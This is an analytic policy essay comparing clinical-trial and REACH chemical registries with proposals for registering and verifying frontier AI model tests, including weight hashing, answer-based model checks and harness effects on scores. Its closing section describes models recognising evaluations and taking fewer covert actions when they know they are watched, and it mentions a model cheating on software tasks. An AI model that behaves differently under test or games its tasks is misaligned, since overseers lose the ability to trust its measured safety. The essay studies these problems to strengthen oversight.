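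Doctors who read the published studies could not have noticed that others were missing. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making the drug look effective by luck. On average, one of them will. If the company publishes only that one, the drug will appear to have worked every time it was tested. If the company had to register all 20 trials in advance, readers would see 19 entries without results and ask what those trials had found.

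The same trick works inside a single trial. If researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes, a useless drug has a 64 per cent chance of appearing to improve at least one of them. Researchers are therefore asked to register the primary outcome, the one measurement by which they intend to judge the treatment, and when they will take it.

### One trial, from entry to publication

In a hypothetical trial, a company tests an antidepressant in 300 teenagers. The primary outcome is their score on a depression scale after eight weeks. If the first patient enrols on 1 March 2023, US law requires the company to register the trial within 21 days, by 22 March.

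Recruitment is slow. In 2024 the company reduces its target to 200 patients and decides to measure depression after 12 weeks instead of eight. It doesn't need the library's permission, but it has to update the entry, and the register keeps the old version with its date so that anyone can compare the two. A change made before the researchers have seen any results is usually innocent, while a later one may be an attempt to make a failed trial look successful. The register shows when the entry changed, but not who had already seen the data.

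The company takes the last measurement of the primary outcome on 30 June 2025, so its results are due a year later. It can postpone the deadline by certifying that it is still seeking approval for the drug. The filing has tables showing how many patients entered and left the trial, their characteristics, the outcomes and the side effects (Gottfried, 2026, *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors*). The company also uploads its full protocol and statistical analysis plan.

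NLM staff then review the filing for errors and inconsistencies. They would query an average night's sleep of 30 hours, a table covering 210 patients when only 200 had enrolled, or an outcome called "improvement" with no scale specified. The company has 25 days to correct or explain the problems.

This is a fairly careful completeness check. But the reviewers don't have the patients' records, so a false table passes if its numbers are plausible and add up. FDA inspectors can examine the underlying records, and in 2026 they did so for a muscular dystrophy treatment that its maker, Capricor Therapeutics, was seeking approval to sell. BioSpace's *Capricor CEO vows to ‘keep going’ after second rejection* reports that the agency said it had found serious problems with the integrity of the data, which the company denies. The FDA is much less likely to inspect a company that has abandoned a drug.

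Finally, the company sends a paper to a medical journal. If the paper's main result is the depression score after four weeks, the registry entry will show that the company had promised eight weeks and later 12, but an editor or someone else has to look it up.

### Journal editors and Congress

Congress had required companies to register some trials since 1997, but many didn't comply. The editors of leading medical journals had more success when, from 2005, they refused to publish a trial unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* discusses this rule alongside the later statute. Deborah Zarin, who then ran the register, and her colleagues counted 13,153 registered trials in May 2005 and 22,714 that October, an increase of 73 per cent.

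The rule worked without fines because companies had to register trials before they knew the results. A company starting a trial hopes to publish a good result in a good journal, so it registers, and the entry is already public if the result turns out to be bad.

But editors have no power over a company that has decided not to publish. Congress addressed this in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, which requires trial results to be reported even if they are never submitted to a journal. The act covers most trials of FDA-regulated drugs and medical devices, except the earliest and smallest. Detailed regulations took effect only in January 2017.

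### How many results arrive

*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full assessment of reporting under those regulations. The researchers downloaded the register every month from March 2018 to September 2019, according to the trade site HealthExec, and identified 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors, the companies and institutions responsible for the trials, had reported 1,722 of them (41 per cent) on time. Including late reports, the share was 64 per cent, so more than a third of the trials had no reported results. DeVito and colleagues called compliance "poor, and not improving".

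Drug companies did better than universities, even though they have more to gain by hiding bad results. Large companies employ people to meet filing deadlines, while a professor who has moved to another hospital may forget. Much of the gap is therefore probably due to neglect, which a reminder can easily fix.

Recent figures are somewhat better, although they measure different things. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to be covered had no results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a campaign group's account, cites 21.5 per cent from an independent tracker that the Oxford researchers built. The figures differ partly because the public entry often doesn't settle whether the law covers a trial, so the FDA and the researchers each have to guess. Neither figure shows that sponsors are more punctual than in 2019, since sponsors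 of some older trials have had years to submit overdue results.

Studies of other groups of trials are no more encouraging. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, from December 2025, examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64 per cent in advance and put results on the register for 46 per cent, though they had published articles on 69 per cent. The law did not cover all of these trials. In Europe, which has its own register, sponsors had fully met the reporting requirements on time for fewer than half of the drug trials with results due, according to Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026). Some sponsors had filed summaries without any patient numbers, and others had blacked out the data.

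Sponsors can also avoid looking late, because the deadline depends on a completion date that they enter themselves. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which some teams deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing" to avoid disclosing the results. An automatic tracker would count those trials as not yet due.

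### Outcomes switched after registration

The best-known study of switched outcomes is COMPare, another Oxford project. According to a summary of its design on the blog Journal Metrics, the team took all 67 randomised trials that five leading medical journals published over about four months in 2015 and 2016, and compared the outcomes in each paper with those the researchers had specified in advance. The team found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the 67. Typically, the paper left out some of the specified outcomes and added new ones without saying so.

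The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some editors replied that a register entry can be a poor summary of a long protocol. That is fair, and an added outcome isn't necessarily dishonest. But these journals had supported the registration rule from the start, and they still published papers that didn't match the plans. Registration had made the switches easy to detect, but nobody had routinely checked for them at these journals before COMPare.

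### Ten notices and no fines

The library runs the register, but the FDA enforces the law. An FDA official described this division as "unique", according to Chapman. The FDA begins with a private warning. If the sponsor hasn't complied after 30 days, it can publish a notice of noncompliance. The sponsor then has another 30 days to comply. After that, the FDA can seek a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day, according to Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020).

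By July 2026 the FDA had published eight notices of noncompliance. The column for fines on its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices is empty. The first notice went to Acceleron Pharma on 27 April 2021, and the response letter on file is dated 13 December. If the maximum daily fine had run from the end of the 30-day compliance period until the date of that letter, Acceleron would have owed about $2 million. Duchesnay and Addex received notices in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*), bringing the total to ten if the FDA sent no others in between.

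The Oxford tracker estimates that the government could have collected more than $120 billion in fines. The figure is a poor legal estimate, because the daily fine cannot start until 30 days after the FDA sends a notice. The agency had sent eight notices when Undark reported the estimate.

The number is small partly because officials have to study each trial's files to establish whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the FDA tried an easier approach and sent automated messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. TranspariMED reports that Christopher Morten, a law professor who had campaigned for fines, worried that this was "more symbolic than substantive". DeVito welcomed the messages but told Undark he feared they would be a one-off.

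There is some evidence that reminders increase reporting. Europe's drug regulator began sending them when it had no power to enforce reporting, and reporting rates rose substantially, according to Sensible Medicine's *The FDA has an invisible clinical trials problem*. Reminders probably work well on professors who forget to report, but they are unlikely to persuade a company that is deliberately hiding a bad result, which is what the register was meant to prevent.

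### Registering an AI test before running it

A developer that tests its own model for dangerous abilities has much the same freedom as a drug company before 2005. It chooses the questions, the scoring and the pass mark, and it can leave a test that went badly out of its report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, but readers can't apply it to a test they don't know about.

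An entry for an AI test could specify the version of the model, the questions, the tools the model may use, how graders will score its answers, and which score would stop the release. It would also need a stopping rule, which in medicine sets when researchers end a trial early. For an AI test, the rule would fix how many times the developer may run the test and which run counts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 per cent chance of passing each run by luck. A developer that runs the test 20 times and reports the best run has an 88 per cent chance of having a pass to show the regulator.

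*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that developers register four things before deciding whether to release a model: the categories of harm, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, the sampling method, and the criteria for the decision. The failure rate is the most useful addition because it determines how large the test has to be. If a model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 300 attempts has a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Registering a target of one in 1,000 would therefore make it hard for a company to present 300 safe answers as a success.

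*Evaluation Cards* (2026) makes a similar proposal for AI tests in general. Evaluators would publicly register their methods, thresholds and decision rules before running a test, and document any departures from them.

Researchers have also pre-registered an AI safety study. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested how a model's measured safety changes when it runs inside a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or work in steps. In advance, the researchers registered 29 choices about the analysis and decided to treat two safety scores as equivalent only if the difference was reliably within two percentage points. They found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it, which is a good reason to fix the method first. They describe pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety testing.

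These are research projects, though, and a company with a product to launch would have more reason to cheat. Cheating would also be easier for it than for a drug company. Nobody can run a trial on 300 teenagers in secret before registering it, but a developer can run a test privately on Monday, see that the model passes, and register the test on Tuesday. The registration date would be correct, but it would be little evidence that the developer registered the test before knowing the result.

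One solution is to register the test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) did this to study how researchers can get the result they want by adjusting a model's settings. The team tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the whole protocol on 25 March 2026, and then ran it on six models released afterwards. Outsiders can do this easily, but a developer could practise on the partly trained versions it has of its next model, so it would have to register before training began or let an independent body keep the test questions.

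### When the tests have to change

The usual objection to registering AI tests in advance is that they go out of date too quickly. A developer may register a set of questions in January and find by June that every new model answers all of them, or that some of the official answers are wrong. Holding the developer to the January plan would then produce a worthless result.

Drug trials also change after registration, so the register dates each amendment and keeps the earlier versions. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) applied a stricter version of this practice to an AI test. The researchers put their predictions, prompts, pass marks and scoring programs in a file and recorded its hash, a digital fingerprint that could also protect training logs. If they later found a flaw, they left the original file in place as the reference for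 experiments already run under it.

Dating the amendments answers most of the objection, but somebody also has to decide which version counts. Capricor says its trial succeeded and the FDA disagrees. The company's chief executive attributes the disagreement partly to the use of different versions of the statistical plan. For an AI test, the version that counts should be the last one filed before anybody has seen a result. To enforce this rule, an auditor would have to search the developer's logs for earlier runs. The yearly audits in Illinois might allow this if the state extended them to testing.

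By filing a hash of its test plan, a company could keep dangerous or easily memorised questions secret until after the test. But it could also file hashes of 50 plans and reveal only the one its model passed. To prevent this, the regulator would have to number every plan and demand a result for each, including abandoned ones. ClinicalTrials.gov is similar in that a company can't delete a trial's entry just because the trial went badly.

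There are few enough frontier developers that an AI regulator could follow up every overdue result by hand, which the FDA has not managed across thousands of trials. The regulator would still need a way to make developers register early, and the journal editors' rule is a better model for that than the FDA's fines. The EU's AI Office, for example, could refuse to accept an unregistered test as evidence in a Model Report. A developer that hoped to rely on a good result would then have to register the test before it knew the score, though registration would not show whether the score it later reported was true.

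## REACH: chemical dossiers filed jointly by competitors

By July 2026 the FDA had not fined anybody for leaving trial results off ClinicalTrials.gov. EU chemicals law relies on a stronger threat, which is that a company can't legally sell a substance it has not registered. The law is the REACH regulation of 2006, short for registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. It applies, with exceptions such as medicines and polymers, to any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year. The registration dossier must contain the information needed for safe use, according to BfR, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki keeps the register. Chemicals already on the market came in gradually, and the last deadline, for the smallest volumes, was 31 May 2018, according to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration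 Is Over. Now What?*

### Three rivals and one solvent

Suppose three companies sell the same solvent. Alder makes 5,000 tonnes a year, Birch 800 and Cedar 50. Before registering, a company must ask ECHA whether anybody has already registered the substance, and ECHA puts the companies in touch. ECHA received 5,131 such inquiries in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

REACH then requires the rivals to submit most of their scientific data together, mainly to avoid repeating tests on animals. The companies choose a lead registrant, here Alder, which files the solvent's hazard classification, summaries of the safety studies and proposals for further tests. Each company separately files its own identity, tonnage and uses.

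The data requirements rise at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes a year, and each company pays only for the data that its own tonnage requires. A 90-day study in rats is normally compulsory from 100 tonnes. Suppose the study costs €150,000, and Alder and Birch are above that threshold while Cedar is below it. If Alder and Birch split the cost equally, each pays €75,000 and Cedar pays nothing. If Cedar later grows past 100 tonnes, it owes €50,000, and Alder and Birch each get €25,000 back. ECHA settles disputes over access to the data.

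Competitors who cooperate this closely could easily break competition law, for example by telling each other how much they produce. To avoid this, they can hire an independent trustee, often a law firm or consultancy, to collect the confidential figures and give the group only what it needs, such as total tonnage or confirmation that all three products are chemically the same. REACH does not require a trustee, and the protection is weak in a small group. If only Alder and Birch took part, either could subtract its own tonnage from the total and learn the other's.

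A company can submit some of its data separately if joint filing would be disproportionately expensive, would reveal commercial secrets, or would tie it to studies it disagrees with. ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left joint submissions in 2025 and found almost all of them non-compliant, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). ECHA had deliberately targeted this small group, but the result fits the suspicion that some companies leave to avoid paying for tests.

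Joint filing also has a free-rider problem. ECHA acknowledged in a 2021 report, summarised by the Food Packaging Forum, that companies have little reason to keep contributing to updates once they have their registration. The same report cited a 2019 finding that 18 per cent of companies had broken the duty to update their registrations.

### What the public sees

ECHA must publish the results of the safety studies, the hazard classification and the advice on safe use. A company can ask it to keep other items confidential, such as the full study summaries, impurities and the overall tonnage band, but must pay a fee and explain for each item how publication would harm its commercial interests. ECHA can reject these requests, and it ruled on 100 of them in 2025. It normally keeps exact tonnages and customer relationships confidential without being asked.

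Most of the AI schemes keep filings confidential by default. New York keeps its quarterly risk summaries entirely confidential, and only the government could see the entries in Hadfield's registry. REACH makes test results public by default because buyers and workers need them, and the trade secrets mostly concern how a company makes a chemical and who buys it. A similar division might work for AI, though some results of weapons tests would be dangerous to publish.

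### A quick check at entry, a slower one later

ECHA checks every new dossier for completeness. Software looks for missing fields, and staff examine some entries by hand, including the reasons a company gives for skipping a test. The regulation explicitly excludes judging the quality of the data at this stage. In 2025 ECHA received 13,978 new and updated dossiers and manually checked 31 per cent of them. It sent 639 requests for missing information and refused 151 registrations, some because the company had not paid the fee. It also invalidated or revoked 206 registrations, some because the company no longer existed.

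In the later compliance check, ECHA's scientists read the study summaries and ask whether the company tested the right substance by an accepted method, and whether its reasons for omitting any test are good enough. They don't repeat the tests. For a few studies, ECHA requests an audit of whether the laboratory followed good practice. It requested 12 audits in 2025, 11 of them chosen at random.

ECHA concluded 190 full compliance checks that year and ruled on 408 companies' claims to be small enough for lower fees. A company's size is much easier to verify than a toxicology study, and one compliance check can cover many companies' dossiers. But agencies may also find it easier to justify checks that bring in money.

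REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 per cent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* (2020) raised the minimum to 20 per cent, to be met by the end of 2023 for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more a year and by the end of 2027 for the rest. The European Commission cited evidence of widespread non-compliance as the reason for the increase and considered 20 per cent realistic for ECHA's resources. By the end of 2025 ECHA had checked 16,100 dossiers, or 23.5 per cent of the total, according to ChemRadar. For substances above 100 tonnes, the share had already reached 34 per cent a year earlier, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025).

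### One compliant dossier in 1,814

Part of the evidence behind the higher minimum came from Germany. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) screened dossiers for substances made or imported at 1,000 tonnes a year or more against the standard requirements on eight topics, called endpoints, such as genetic damage, reproductive harm and build-up in living things. Of the 1,814 dossiers with a result, one met the requirements on every endpoint, and 58 per cent had missing or inadequate information on at least one. The screening was inconclusive for the other 42 per cent, usually because the company had used data on a similar chemical or argued that a test was unnecessary.

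Most of the non-compliant dossiers failed on only one or two of the eight endpoints, so the result is less damning than it sounds. If each endpoint had a 10 per cent chance of being faulty, independently of the others, 57 per cent of dossiers would contain at least one fault. A missing study also doesn't mean that a chemical is dangerous or that anybody lied. But one common fault was that the tested material did not match the registered substance, which no completeness check would catch. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reporting tests of an earlier version of its model.

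Umweltbundesamt's *REACH Compliance* (2020), a later German study of substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, found that an average of 24 per cent of the data for each endpoint was non-compliant and another 31 per cent was too complex to judge. The 24 per cent figure does not show an improvement on 58 per cent, because it counts endpoints, and a dossier fails if even one endpoint is non-compliant.

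ECHA's own checks have produced similar figures. By the end of 2013, it had found 69 per cent of the dossiers it evaluated non-compliant, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*. The Food Packaging Forum reported that in 2017 ECHA asked for more data in 151 of 222 cases, or 68 per cent. ECHA picks many dossiers because something about them looks wrong, so these percentages overstate the problem across the whole register. The German screening is better evidence of the overall problem because it covered high-volume chemicals generally.

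The completeness check at entry and the later checks give very different results. In 2025 ECHA asked for missing information in fewer than 5 per cent of incoming dossiers, so a regulator that ran only the completeness check would have concluded that its register was in good order.

### What happens after a failed check

ECHA sends the company a draft decision, takes comments from the company and national authorities, and sets a deadline for the missing data. The deadline can be years away if the company has to run new animal studies, and the company can normally keep selling the chemical in the meantime. From 2021 to 2025 ECHA issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 pieces of information, an average of about 5.6 per decision, according to ChemRadar's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026).

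About 70 per cent of companies had supplied the information ECHA wanted when it followed up in 2025. ECHA referred the other 30 per cent of cases to national governments, which set and impose the penalties. Compliance was 64 per cent in 2013 and 72 per cent in 2014, according to CHEManager's *ECHA publishes REACh Evaluation Report 2014*, so the rate seems to have changed little in a decade. After receiving the missing data in 2025, ECHA recommended that governments consider further safety measures in more than 15 per cent of cases.

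Inspectors also found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, in a recent enforcement project based on 2,603 checks in 29 countries, according to the Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026). The ban on unregistered chemicals is therefore much weaker at the border than the statute suggests, particularly for parcels that online sellers send directly to customers.

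The Commission had planned to address both problems in a revision of REACH, which it announced in 2020 and then repeatedly postponed. An internal review board rejected a first version in September 2025. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) reports that the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, told the European Parliament on 27 April 2026 that the Commission would not issue the proposal. She said companies needed legal certainty. SCI's *EU REACH regulation* reports that the German chemical industry's association welcomed the decision.

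The Commission now intends to update parts of REACH through comitology, in which committees of national officials approve technical changes without a full new law. It has also promised stricter enforcement against imports. In August, *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (The Brussels Times, 2026) still predicted no major changes soon.

### The arithmetic of sampling

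If officials pick dossiers at random, the chance that they check at least one of a company's faulty dossiers is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the share of dossiers they check and n is the number of faulty dossiers the company has filed.

| Faulty dossiers | Chance of at least one check at 5% | Chance at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 64% | 99% |

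Raising the rate of checks from 5 to 20 per cent made it much more likely that a big chemical company with ten bad dossiers would have at least one checked, but a small importer with one bad dossier still has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding a check. ECHA improves its chances of finding bad dossiers by prioritising certain ones, including those with data filed separately, but a company that knows the criteria can try to avoid meeting them.

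The legal minimum is also spread over many years of checks. In 2025 ECHA checked nearly 1,200 dossiers, about 1.7 per cent of the total. At that rate, the company with ten faulty dossiers has about a one in six chance of having at least one of them checked in any year. This is tolerable for a solvent that people will use for decades, but an AI model may be off the market before a regulator checks its filing.

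Checks are also only a modest deterrent if a company that is caught usually just has to supply the missing data. Suppose a company skips a €500,000 study and there is a 20 per cent chance that ECHA will later demand it. The company would then pay €100,000 on average, so it saves €400,000. A regulator that checks a fifth of entries would have to fine a company it caught €2 million, on top of the cost of the study, to remove that gain. If the regulator checked every entry, the company would gain only from paying for the study later, even without a fine.

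### What AI laboratories could file together

Joint filing suits chemicals because companies that sell the same solvent are selling the same molecule, so one rat study covers them all. AI developers' models differ from one another, so a test of one is poor evidence about another. The closest AI equivalent to a shared chemical is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, offered by a dozen cloud companies. Those companies could share one set of safety tests, as long as each reported any changes it had made to the model or its safeguards.

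Competing laboratories could still share the cost of building tests, which would also make their results easier to compare. A trustee could hold the questions so that no laboratory could train on them. It could also collect incident counts and publish a total, but with so few laboratories this would raise the same problem as with two solvent makers, so a range would be safer than an exact figure. The regulator would also need a say in the tests, because laboratories that share the cost all benefit from tests that are cheap and easy to pass.

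### Few entries, and much more work on each

A frontier registry would be far smaller than ECHA's. The Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to cross its compute thresholds. If each filed four entries a year, a regulator would receive 60, less than a third of the number of compliance checks ECHA completed in 2025. With so few entries, sampling would be a poor way to save effort. If a laboratory misreported one of its four models and the regulator checked 20 per cent of entries, the misreport would usually go undetected, as the top row of the table shows.

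Checking AI entries could take more labour than checking chemical dossiers. ECHA's scientists can compare a study with agreed test methods, and a molecule doesn't change after registration. An official checking an AI entry might need to go through training logs, question engineers and rerun tests on expensive hardware. If that took half a person-year for each entry, 60 entries would need 30 full-time specialists. The EU's AI Office, with about 125 staff, could perhaps manage this by neglecting other work, but New York's newly staffed office could not. Qualified specialists are also scarce, and AI laboratories pay them better.

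A regulator could reduce the work by opening every entry but checking only a sample of its claims. Suppose an entry makes 40 claims about a model and officials check eight, chosen at random after the company has filed. They have a 92 per cent chance of picking at least one false claim if ten are false, but only a 20 per cent chance if one is. A careful company would misstate only the claim that mattered most, so officials should always check the compute figure and the tests on which the company based its decision to release the model, and sample the rest at random.

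## Checking which model an entry describes and whether its safety claims hold

A chemist with a sample can check whether a company tested the right material, but an AI product has no fixed composition. It combines the model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions the developer puts before every conversation), filters that block some questions and answers, tools such as a web browser, and settings such as how long the model may reason. Training new weights takes months, but the developer can change everything else in an afternoon without telling anyone.

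One name can also cover several products. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final version and a "railfree" one. ChatGPT customers get a third product, in which OpenAI adds a system prompt and filters to the model. A filing that reports a test result for "GPT-5.6 Sol" is incomplete unless the company specifies which of these it tested.

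An entry should list the weights, system prompt, filters, tools and settings separately, each with a version number and date. Under the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues, whether a developer must file a new entry depends on size, compute and data, so a developer could remove its filter against bioweapons questions without having to file one.

### Hashes, signatures and sampled answers

The simplest way to identify a model's weights is for the developer to put a hash of the weights file in the entry. If an inspector later hashes the file on the company's servers and gets the same result, the file is identical to the registered one. A model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes up two terabytes, which a server reading two gigabytes a second could hash in about 17 minutes.

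A mismatch shows that the weights differ but not whether the difference matters, since changing a single parameter can cause one. A match verifies only the file that the inspector checked. The company could keep that file on a spare server and run a different one for its customers.

Attested hardware can partly close this gap. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the server loads a model, the chip hashes what it has loaded, adds a random number that the regulator has just sent, and signs the result with the key. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records and the hash against the registry entry. The random number stops the company from replaying an old signature. A valid reply shows that this machine has loaded the registered weights, but not that the company's other machines have, or that the filter in front of the model still works. Because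 the company physically holds the chip, the check is reliable only if the chip resists tampering.

People with no access to the servers can still compare answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed sending the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to a commercial service that claims to offer it. Both give varied answers, so the test compares whole collections of them. It counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position, and then calculates:

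Distance = average matches within the trusted sample + average matches within the service's sample − 2 × average matches between the samples

If pairs of answers from the same source match in 12 positions on average, and pairs from different sources also match in 12, the distance is zero. If pairs from different sources match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The researchers then check how often a distance that large would arise by chance.

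With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantisation, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save money. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used in the simulations, only one or two services would have failed by chance if all had been running the published weights unaltered. Some of the 11 gave answers that differed more from the original model's than a different model's answers would have. The figures are too old to describe today's services, but later researchers have built on the method.

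Most of the newer work is about resellers that advertise an expensive model and supply a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the 2024 test and a fingerprinting method on three unofficial resellers, and both methods found discrepancies in one reseller's "GPT-5". The paper warns that passing the test does not prove that a reseller supplies the advertised model, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *KBF* (2026), which fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions in its trial and wrongly flagged none of the 16 controls, where no model had been substituted. With only 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17 per cent.

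A reseller can make detection harder by substituting the cheap model for only some requests. If it does so for 5 per cent of them, an auditor who sends 20 requests has a 36 per cent chance of getting no answers from the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to give. Its test also has to allow for honest providers, whose settings and system prompts slightly shift all the answers.

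Regulators may find *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) more useful, because its method detects whether a service has changed since an earlier date. The method searches for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to come next, so that even a tiny change in the model's weights can change which one it picks. Repeating those prompts later reveals changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of the next best method that uses only the model's answers.

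An official could collect a model's answers while testing it for its registry entry, keep the prompts secret, and send them again every week from an ordinary customer account. Using an ordinary account matters because a company that recognised the regulator's requests could send them to the registered version while giving customers a different one. If comparing the old and new answers raised an alarm, the company would have to explain what had changed. This method doesn't work on a model that the company doesn't sell, because outsiders can't query it.

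### One model, three changes

Even with perfect detection, the regulator needs a rule for which changes require a new entry. Suppose a registered model has 10^12 active parameters, was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and scores 40 per cent on a test of dangerous biology. Its filter stops 95 per cent of harmful requests. The developer then quantises the weights from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of laboratory biology, and replaces the filter with a faster one that stops only 80 per cent of harmful requests.

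A compute rule might require a new entry when training compute grows by 20 per cent. A capability rule might require one when the model's score on a registered test for dangerous capabilities rises by five points. The test scores below are invented.

| Change | Extra training compute | Compute rule | Biology score | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised weights | Almost none | No new entry | 40% to 39% | No new entry |
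| Fine-tuning on biology | 6 × 10^21 FLOP (0.002%) | No new entry | 39% to 55% | New entry |
| Weaker filter | None for the model itself | No new entry | 55%, without the filter | No new entry |

The compute rule misses every change, including the fine-tuning that makes the model much more dangerous. The capability rule catches the fine-tuning but misses the change to the filter, because developers usually measure dangerous abilities with the filters off. With the changed filter, 20 in 100 harmful requests get through instead of five. To catch that, the rule also has to require tests of the product as customers receive it.

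The fine-tuned model should have a full new entry. The quantised version needs only a dated amendment with its new hash and a short retest, since reducing the precision of the weights sometimes changes what a model refuses as well as what it knows. The new filter also needs an amendment, with new test results for the product as sold. The drop is so large that officials should question the company before the filter goes live.

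A drawback of the capability rule is that a company must test a model to learn whether it has to register it. Developers that change something every day could not run a full set of tests each time, but they could run a short automatic set after every change and the full set when a result changes. The compute rule is still worth keeping as a backstop because it works even when the tests are bad. It would sometimes require an unnecessary entry, for example after a long training run on minor languages, but this is a small burden.

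### One model, two scores

A test score also depends on the harness, the software that runs the model through the test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs a series of benchmarks, tested OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

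With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is almost as wide when both harnesses use the maximum setting, with 62.7 per cent on Standard and 98.6 per cent on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

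In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing old material similarly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. News outlets nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that Sol had scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this mistake too.

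ARC Prize publishes and labels both figures, and each is a fair measure of something different. A registry can't rely on companies to do the same. A company advertising a model will prefer the harness that brings out its best performance, but on a test of whether the model can help build a weapon, the company gains from the harness that lets the model forget and so score lower. If a score of 80 per cent triggered stricter security, a gap like Astra's would let the company choose whether the stricter security applied.

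Filings should therefore name the harness, settings, budget and number of attempts. For tests of dangerous abilities, the harness should be at least as good as the one in the company's own products, since a criminal will use the best one available. Scoring needs the same care, because METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating by the model. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to groups of agents.

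### When the model recognises the test

A language model may be able to tell that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, not far below the human baseline of 0.92. Models have improved considerably since then.

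A model's recognition that it is being tested is a problem because it can change how the model behaves. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight has this effect. In one of their experiments, from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of the test than when they weren't.

A model's ability to recognise tests can badly distort a filed result. Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of test scenarios as tests, and misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The company accurately reports an average of 0.95 per cent. In real use, where hardly anything looks like a test, the rate is close to 5 per cent. Running ten times as many tests would only estimate the 0.95 per cent more precisely, and registering the test in advance wouldn't correct the error either.

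Testers can make scenarios more realistic, for example by building them from real customer requests, and can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. A filing could report how often those signs appeared. But a model may suspect a test without writing it down, so a lack of signs is weak evidence that it suspected nothing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings where researchers tested the model.

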